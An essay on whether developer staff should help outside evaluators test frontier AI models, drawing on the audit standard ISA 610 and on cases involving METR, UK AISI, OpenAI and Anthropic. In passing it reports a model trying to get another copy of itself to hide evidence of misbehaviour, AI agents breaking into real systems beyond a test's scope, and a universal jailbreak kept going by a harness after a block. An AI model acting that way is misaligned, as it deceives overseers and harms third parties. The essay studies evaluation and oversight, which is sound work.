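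|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours |

In an audit this would be a significant judgment, and METR made it without delegating any of it to OpenAI. But because it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it inferred that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and it did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research. In its account, METR does not mention rechecking OpenAI's scores.

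METR also depended on OpenAI to learn how the model behaved inside the company. OpenAI reported incidents that its own monitoring had caught, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but it could not test whether the monitoring had missed others. It explained that testing this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

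### Who could stop publication

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

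METR had accepted the same condition for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about METR's report, said METR had removed details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. He saw no effect on the conclusions or tone.

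According to the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators must submit their work for written approval before they publish it. The terms also define OpenAI's confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. An evaluator who found, a week before release, that a model would help with a cyberattack would therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell the public, even if they had designed and run the test alone. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but an evaluator and a developer could easily disagree about whether a harsh sentence is a factual error.

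Money matters less in METR's case than in an audit firm's. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, whatever they find, but some decline. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it free access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In other cases the developer does the testing and writes the argument, and the outside evaluator reviews both. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report arguing that there was very little risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage, for example by secretly weakening safety research or planting flaws in code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses that argument and the evidence for it.

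METR started work on 20 August and published on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 stayed below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. This team criticises the company's safety case from inside, so it is the closest equivalent in these evaluations to an internal audit function.

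Only Anthropic's employees could see much of what METR needed to know, so METR drew up a checklist of ten assumptions and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

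A checklist answer is only the company's claim, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. A single interview could have exposed a careless or widely known falsehood, but was unlikely to expose one that only a few engineers knew about.

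Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

METR could not directly verify the estimates Anthropic supplied of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also considered using its own examples of bad behaviour to test Anthropic's monitoring software. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match what the software was meant to detect. That decision may well have been right, but it meant that Anthropic's staff influenced which tests METR ran.

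Both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR eventually agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic had overstated what some of its tests could rule out. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and made no changes.

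This arrangement became a regular one. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review in March. METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was less favourable. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR had again used non-public material, and receiving it did not prevent METR from publishing a negative finding.

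### Test questions and experiments from OpenAI

The work was divided differently in UK AISI's test of whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's playbook, OpenAI provided the malicious requests, and the institute's experts tried to get the model to answer them. The experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the requests. They then used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from one turn to the next and after a request was blocked.

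In the audit example, this would be the reverse of direct assistance, with the manufacturer choosing the sixty invoices and the external auditor checking them. A developer that supplies the requests could, deliberately or not, leave out the kind that its safeguards handle worst. Here the institute's attack succeeded anyway, so the choice did not protect OpenAI. If the attack had failed, readers would have had more reason to ask who picked the requests.

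UK AISI sometimes uses its own methods rather than a developer's material. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes applying them to Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early, pre-release version of Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods in more detail.

For gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI did nearly all the testing itself. Its staff retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether a malicious user could give them a high level of capability in biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI thought few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise for such experiments, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results.

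Over several weeks, the reviewers received records of the tests and details of the retraining, and made recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI's staff carried out the experiments and OpenAI decided which advice to take, whereas an external auditor who uses direct assistance decides how the internal auditor does the test.

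For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also invited outside specialists to try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its own assessment. This is the reverse of direct assistance, because the outsiders supply the work and the company draws the conclusion.

### Separate investigations of one incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a cyber test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had designed the test conditions itself. Its researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off safety classifiers, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic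 said it was conducting its own inquiry.

Each organisation then investigated the behaviour of Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos 5, and both published on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran experiments for the institute in simulated copies of the original test and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic's alignment team studied the records of the original runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independently performed.

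| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting up and running the original test | UK AISI |
| Detecting the incident | UK AISI |
| Running simulated copies of the test for the institute's investigation | UK AISI |
| Analysing the original runs for Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic |
| Publishing the findings | Each organisation, in a report of its own |

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

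Anthropic had meanwhile found other incidents in its own testing. In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems during cyber exercises that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's staff ran these exercises as part of the company's regular testing before release. This was not direct assistance, because Anthropic was using the exercises to assess its own models, and the partner supplied the tests but had no published opinion for the staff's work to support.

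Anthropic published an analysis of the incidents and signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, which the two sides could agree to extend. METR could see transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did) from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, whom the company allowed to share confidential information. These terms gave METR much broader access than it had to GPT-5.6 Sol.

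Anthropic's staff still had to gather the records. Their first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Fetching records is ordinary cooperation, like a clerk's search for invoices, but an outside evaluator may not be able to tell if the records are incomplete, even when employees can speak freely.

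### Why none of these cases is direct assistance

In audit terms, the developers' staff mostly gave ordinary cooperation or did work for their own company that the evaluator later used.

| Evaluation | What the developer's staff did | What the outside evaluator did | Nearest equivalent in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Gave access, a setup guide, answers, incident reports and benchmark scores | Chose, ran and graded its tests, then judged the risk | Ordinary cooperation, plus use of OpenAI's own scores |
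| METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Tested the models, wrote the argument and answered questions | Reviewed the evidence, asked for more and interviewed one employee | Use of the developer's own work |
| UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards | Supplied the malicious requests | Devised and carried out the attack | Ordinary cooperation, except that the developer chose the requests |
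| Outside review of the gpt-oss experiments | Designed and ran the experiments | Recommended changes to the methods | Use of the developer's own work |
| METR's investigation of the four incidents | Gathered transcripts and did a separate analysis | Agreed to investigate independently | Ordinary cooperation |

The closest case to direct assistance is Anthropic's second look at the pressure on its model's chain of thought. METR raised the question, and Anthropic's staff did new work to answer it. According to METR, it asked for further details and Anthropic decided how to find them. An external auditor does much the same when she asks the finance director to explain an odd figure. This would have met the audit definition of direct assistance if METR had told Anthropic's staff which training records to examine and what to count as pressure, and had then rechecked some of the records.

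OpenAI's advice on elicitation also comes close to direct assistance. OpenAI gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, the interface that users are likely to rely on. That can protect against an unfairly low score. But the company advises the evaluator on how to do the test, and the evaluator does not direct anyone at the company.

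Published reports may leave out informal help. METR's small review team shared a chat channel with Anthropic's staff during the sabotage review, and the final report might not mention a quick request there to rerun a test or correct a setting. Evaluators who work with unreleased models probably need such help occasionally. No evaluator has reported a clear instance of direct assistance in the known cases, but this does not prove that it never happens in AI evaluations.

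### What the rules say about evaluators' independence

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most rules in calling for outside evaluation. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could pose large-scale risks. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise, good information security and a commitment to protect commercial secrets. The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access and time. It has no rule on whether they may use the developer's staff for part of the work.

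California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under the current law, a developer can report that an outside evaluator tested its model without explaining what the developer's employees contributed to the test.

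The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, proposed a set of standards in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level is limited in time and scope. At the highest, auditors would check a company continuously and in enough depth to detect deliberate deception. The levels therefore rank audits mainly by how much the auditor can see and how little she must take on trust, whereas ISA 610 covers who performs each test and on whose instructions.

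OpenAI has proposed a list of what evaluation reports should contain, hoping to influence national and international standards. Evaluators would state what claim they were testing, what the tasks involved, and which version of the model they used, with which tools and safeguards. They would also report the budget, their elicitation methods and their checks for distorted results. The list does not include the names or employers of the people who did each step. An evaluator could satisfy every item even if the developer's engineers had set up the harness, run the tests and graded the answers.

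Developers set some of the conditions under which their own models are evaluated. After its incidents, Anthropic introduced containment requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. For now, an evaluator's independence depends mostly on its own policies, such as METR's refusal of payment, and on the contract it can negotiate, such as one that gives OpenAI the right to approve publications.

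## Whether the objections to direct assistance apply to AI evaluators

None of the known AI evaluations involved direct assistance, but an evaluator short of time could easily start using it. She might borrow an engineer from the developer for a week and have him run some of her tests. Writers on AI seem not to have asked whether ISA 610 would allow this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it takes many of its proposals from financial auditing. It even cites another IAASB standard, ISA 705, on how an auditor should respond when a company refuses access. Applying the rules on direct assistance to AI evaluators is therefore an inference, and an evaluator could reasonably reject parts of it.

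### Whether developer staff resemble internal auditors

ISA 610 allows direct assistance only from members of an internal audit function and excludes people with operational duties. Most of the developer staff who could help an evaluator have such duties. They trained the model, built its safeguards or wrote the software around it, so they resemble the manufacturer's sales-ledger manager more than its internal auditor.

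Few AI developers seem to have a department like internal audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could set up one that reports directly to the board. They found little evidence that outside checks on developers currently cover how these companies govern themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions internal assessors who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the company's own tests, a phrase that doesn't specify whether the assessors must report to the board.

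A separate team of this kind might be objective enough to help but lack the competence that ISA 610 also requires. Gomez and colleagues note that checking a model's behaviour requires scarce AI safety specialists, whereas ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring. The engineers who know best how to tune the model are often the ones who built it. A developer could hire outside specialists to work under an employee who leads its internal audit, but the specialists would depend on the developer for their contract.

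The American rules on internal control would also let an evaluator consider using staff from other departments. Those staff would still have to be objective, which rules out the people who built the model.

Papers on AI auditing also use the term "internal auditor" in different ways. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) applies it to developers that evaluate their own systems, and describes their independence as compromised, though making them accountable to the board could help. *AI auditing* (2024) applies it to anyone who has a contract with the company being audited. By that definition, the accounting firm that audits the manufacturer is an internal auditor, and so is METR when it signs an agreement with Anthropic. This definition highlights the influence that a contract gives the company, but it doesn't distinguish METR's employees from Anthropic's.

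### Employment, earlier work and shares

The objection that the helper works for the company is somewhat stronger in AI evaluation. A client's internal auditor belongs to a profession with standards on objectivity and may report to the board. A developer's engineer is unlikely to have either protection. Brundage and colleagues consider even an internal audit department, on its own, too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. Their view does not quite settle whether an evaluator may use the company's staff, because she would supervise them and draw the conclusions herself.

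Self-review is a more serious problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' own teams typically assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose an engineer runs the developer's cyber tests in March and tells management that the model is below the danger threshold. If an outside evaluator borrows him in April for similar tests, every successful attack he records will cast doubt on his own report. ISA 610 bars internal auditors from retesting work they have reported to management, and the same rule would exclude him. At an AI company with few specialists, it could exclude everyone with the right skills.

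Owning shares in the developer makes an engineer's conflict of interest much larger than it usually is in an audit. An engineer with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a finding that the model is dangerous delays its release and reduces the company's value by 5 percent. An audit finding such as a wrong date on an invoice rarely affects the share price.

ISA 610 does not count ordinary pay as a financial interest. If a developer gives shares to all its senior engineers, one could argue that the shares are part of their ordinary pay, so the standard would not clearly cover them. An evaluator who copied the standard would need to add that such shares count as a financial interest.

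Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They don't exclude all shareholders because many experts own shares, and excluding them might leave too few people to do the audits. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. By itself, the recommendation would let the engineer help as long as he disclosed his $2 million. But they also want independent third parties to do the auditing, so the shareholders they had in mind were presumably former employees.

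### Cost, time and advance knowledge

European regulators feared that companies would use the audit fee to press auditors to accept direct assistance. This objection is weaker for evaluators who charge the developer nothing. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Other evaluators may have less secure funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. Free labour from a developer could therefore still tempt some evaluators.

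AI evaluators are probably under more time pressure than auditors. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases roughly 110 days apart. An audit firm usually returns to the same company each year and knows its systems, while an evaluator may face a new model and new software every time. If she has three weeks and the developer offers an engineer who can set everything up in a day, she may lose a week by refusing.

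An evaluator may also worry about offending the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe developers' models risk losing access to them. An external auditor has a legal right to the company's records. An evaluator without such a right may find it hard to refuse help that the developer wants her to accept.

Advance knowledge of the tests does more lasting damage in AI evaluation than in auditing. An auditor whose sample of invoices leaks can choose different invoices next year, but evaluators often reuse tests so that they can compare models. If a developer trains a model on the test questions, even by accident, the model's later scores may reflect memory instead of ability.

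Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest hiding recognisable text in the tests so that the auditor can detect whether a model was trained on them. A developer's engineer who grades answers for the evaluator has to view the material, so the evaluator would have to give up part of this protection.

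The loss may be smaller than it seems, because the developer often receives the questions anyway. Evaluators who test a model through its owner's online interface send the owner their questions in readable form, according to a technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but Trask and his co-authors know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that a test could stay secret.

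The engineer would still learn more than the questions themselves, such as how the evaluator marks answers and which results worry her. She could limit the damage by giving him only tests she has already published or plans to retire.

### What the public expects

The British regulator banned direct assistance mainly because it thought shareholders expected auditors to be visibly independent. The public has had less time to form expectations about AI evaluation, and many AI audits would not meet the expectation that shareholders have. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that more than two thirds of the audits divided the evaluation among several parties, most of which were neither external nor independent.

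Some critics already object to evaluations in which no developer staff did any testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two experts quoted in Common Dreams wanted a federal body to investigate such incidents. They complained that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined this one did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice more broadly, warning that evaluations can be biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

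People who distrust an investigation because the developer consented to it would presumably trust it even less if the developer's engineers had done some of the work. But an evaluator can describe the engineers' role in her report, which an ordinary audit opinion does not do. The objection that direct assistance reduces public trust is therefore about as strong here as in auditing, and its strength depends a good deal on what the evaluator discloses.

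### The case for borrowing staff

Companies use direct assistance in audits mostly to save money and time. AI evaluators have a better reason to want it, because they may get the wrong answer without it.

According to Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. When an evaluation needs someone with both, the best candidate may already work for the developer.

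Some of the tools are also inside the company. The Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if the methods would reveal trade secrets or the equipment is too sensitive to share. It wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information necessary. Security risks also justify some caution. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but a developer might still prefer that its own employee handle an unreleased model.

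The best argument for using the developer's staff is that an evaluator working alone may underestimate the model. OpenAI calls avoidable weak elicitation a "measurement failure", because the score does not measure what the model can do. For example, it reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. An evaluator who did not know this might leave the feature out and tell the public that a dangerous model was harmless. Refusing help with elicitation may therefore make an evaluator's result less accurate, whereas an external auditor who refuses help with sixty invoices reaches the same result more slowly.

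Much of this help, such as OpenAI's guidance on elicitation, does not require the developer's staff to perform the tests. When investigating incidents, METR wants to run the models itself and interview the developer's employees, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Evaluators can also send their own people into the company. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, it described similar work at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. This lets evaluators work on systems that can't be taken outside the company, without depending on the developer's employees to test them.

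Former employees are another source of expertise. If a long waiting period would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let people who left recently work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They admit that a lead auditor could then serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, but they do not think this defeats their proposal, since it could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules.

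None of these alternatives completely replaces the engineer. If he knows a better way to prompt the model, he can leave it out of a written guide as easily as out of a test. But an evaluator who does the tuning herself can still try methods the guide doesn't mention. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors be free to choose their own elicitation methods.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Forum's members build the models, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would get more work if independent audits became common.

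### An invented evaluation

Suppose a government institute has three weeks to test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. It plans 400 attempts to break into practice networks and sets the danger threshold at 40 successes, or 10 percent. The lead evaluator wants to borrow an engineer from the developer.

The evaluator would first have to reject, under ISA 610's conditions, anyone who helped build the model or has a significant stake in its success. Suppose the developer has a separate assurance team that reports to the board, and offers an engineer from that team who never worked on the model and owns no shares. The developer promises in writing not to interfere, and the engineer promises to keep the tests secret, including from colleagues who train the next model. The evaluator can then consider each task.

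| Task | May the engineer do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Install the test environment | Yes | He follows her instructions, and she can check that it works |
| Run fixed test scripts | Yes | The scripts leave him almost no choices |
| Tune the model for the test | No | The task is high-risk and requires a lot of judgment |
| Grade 400 transcripts | Only the clear cases | Some need a simple check, but others need judgment |
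| Decide whether the model meets the danger threshold | No | This is the main judgment of the evaluation |

A faulty installation could lower the score, because a missing file could make a network impossible to break into. The evaluator can check for this by running a known solution on every network, since the solution will fail only if the installation is at fault.

The developer's engineer could run some of the scripts twice and keep the worse result. The evaluator should therefore have the software send every record straight to a computer that he cannot alter. She also needs to confirm that he used the right version of the model. Running the scripts again will not give identical results because, as the Forum notes, frontier models do not always respond in the same way, so a few different outcomes would not show that he did anything wrong.

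Grading is easy if success means that the model retrieved a hidden file, because the engineer can check whether the file's contents appear in the transcript. Grading is much harder if the model found the file by exploiting a mistake in the test. How an evaluator counts such attempts can decide the result, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator should write a rule for the clear cases and have the engineer pass all other cases to her.

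Counting to 40 takes no judgment, but if the model succeeds 38 times, the evaluator has to judge whether 400 attempts were enough and whether a determined attacker would do better. ISA 610 would reserve those judgments for her, even if the engineer knew more about cyberattacks.

### What regrading can find

Suppose the engineer reports 30 successes, a rate of 7.5 percent, which is well below the threshold. The evaluator regrades 60 of the 400 transcripts, chosen at random. If the engineer misgraded 5 percent of the transcripts, her sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95^60 is about 0.95.

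Five percent of 400 transcripts is 20. If he marked 20 successes as failures, the true total is 50, and the model is over the threshold. So in this case her check would very probably find an error large enough to reverse the conclusion.

Regrading a sample works less well near the threshold. If he reports 37 successes and has wrongly marked four others as failures, the true total is 41. With four wrong grades among the 400 transcripts, she has less than an even chance of finding one in a sample of 60. She would have to regrade about 210 to have a 95 percent chance, so she might as well regrade all 400.

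### Why regrading cannot reveal weak elicitation

Now suppose she ignored ISA 610's conditions and let the engineer tune the model too. He sets a low limit on how much text it can process and leaves out the feature that condenses earlier work. Halfway through most attacks, the model loses track of what it has tried and stops. It succeeds in 30 of 400 attempts, and he grades every transcript correctly.

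The evaluator regrades 60 transcripts and agrees with the developer's employee on every one. The share of wrong grades in the formula is now zero, so her chance of finding one is 1 − 1^60, or zero, and would still be zero if she regraded all 400. The transcripts record what the model did with the employee's settings, but she needs to know what it could have done with better ones.

An evaluator who reads the transcripts carefully might notice some symptoms, such as the model refusing many tasks or reaching the text limit in most attempts. But she can't tell from the transcripts how the model would have responded to a prompt that nobody tried.

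She has to do some of the tuning herself to check it. Suppose she repeats 40 attempts with her own harness and a higher limit. If the engineer's settings were as good as hers, she should expect about three successes. If she gets twelve, she knows his version understated the model's ability. If she gets three, she knows much less, because both of them may have missed something. She could raise the limit again and see whether the score keeps rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who find such a rise describe their result as a lower bound.

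This makes elicitation a worse task to hand over than any task in the invoice example. Careless tuning nearly always makes a model look weaker, which is the result a developer hoping to release it would want, whereas careless invoice checks err in both directions. An evaluator would also find it hard to tell whether the engineer was biased, tired or simply unaware of a better method.

She could still benefit from his skill by inviting him, after she finishes her own tests, to tune the model as well as he can and run it again. If his version succeeds 60 times, she should count that as evidence of danger, because he had little reason to exaggerate it, but she can ignore a score lower than hers. In audit terms, his run is then evidence from the company rather than a substitute for her own work.

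### A ban on borrowed staff

An evaluator could follow the British and Australian example and refuse all direct assistance. The rule would be easy to explain, and readers would know that nobody at the developer had run or graded a test.

In the hypothetical evaluation, grading each transcript takes 15 minutes, so the evaluator's team would spend 100 hours on all 400. With the engineer's help, it would spend 15 hours regrading 60, plus some time on supervision and the unclear cases. The ban therefore means up to 85 extra hours of work for the team, which is a lot in a three-week evaluation.

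Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, which would let evaluators hire more graders without taking money directly from the company they are evaluating. Money would help less with elicitation, because people with the right skills may not want to leave their jobs. An evaluator who still lacked staff would have to run fewer tests. France's national evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends starting with what matters for the decision at hand.

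A ban could also make evaluators too cautious about asking for advice, as the Chartered IIA feared for auditors in Britain. The harm would be greater in AI evaluation, because an evaluator who did not ask how to set up the harness might publish a score that was far too low. The rule would have to say explicitly that the developer's staff may answer questions, write guides and repair their own systems.

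### Permission with safeguards

The evaluator could instead allow direct assistance under conditions like those of ISA 610. The engineer would install the environment, run the scripts and grade the clear cases, while the evaluator tuned the model and drew the conclusions. She would keep most of the 85 hours and spend the rest vetting him, arranging the agreements and checking his work.

ISA 610 would need changes to suit AI evaluation. Employees' shares in the developer would have to count as a financial interest even when they are part of ordinary pay. The secrecy agreement would have to last for years, since the evaluator may want to reuse the tests on later models. Developers would also have to promise not to make access conditional on using their staff. Otherwise a developer could, for example, offer the evaluator three weeks of access with its engineer or none.

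Someone would also have to check that evaluators followed the rules, and they have no equivalent of the regulators who inspect audit files. Brundage and colleagues propose a regulator modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until one exists, readers would have to trust the evaluator's own account of how closely she supervised the engineer.

### Permission with public disclosure

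A third possibility is to allow any division of the work but require the evaluator to publish who did what. Her report would list who installed the environment, ran the scripts, tuned the model, graded the transcripts and judged the result. It would also give each person's employer, any shares they hold in the developer, and the number of grades she rechecked. For the invented evaluation, this would take about a page.

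Disclosure need not reveal anything dangerous. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible while withholding details such as hazardous datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. Disclosing that a developer's engineer graded 300 transcripts would reveal neither. But a contract like OpenAI's might let the developer remove that disclosure, so the evaluator would need to secure the right to publish it before she started.

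A rule that only requires disclosure mainly disadvantages readers. They may learn that the developer's engineer tuned the model, but they cannot tell whether it would have scored 8 percent or 30 percent if somebody else had tuned it. The evaluator is in a much better position to judge this, but the rule lets her leave it to them. Some readers would dismiss a sound evaluation because of a minor contribution, and others would not read the disclosure.

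However, disclosure would produce the kind of evidence on quality that auditing still lacks. If evaluators published who did each task, researchers could later compare the scores from developer-tuned tests with what users did with the same models after release. A ban on direct assistance would prevent that comparison, and under safeguards without disclosure, researchers would lack the information needed to make it.
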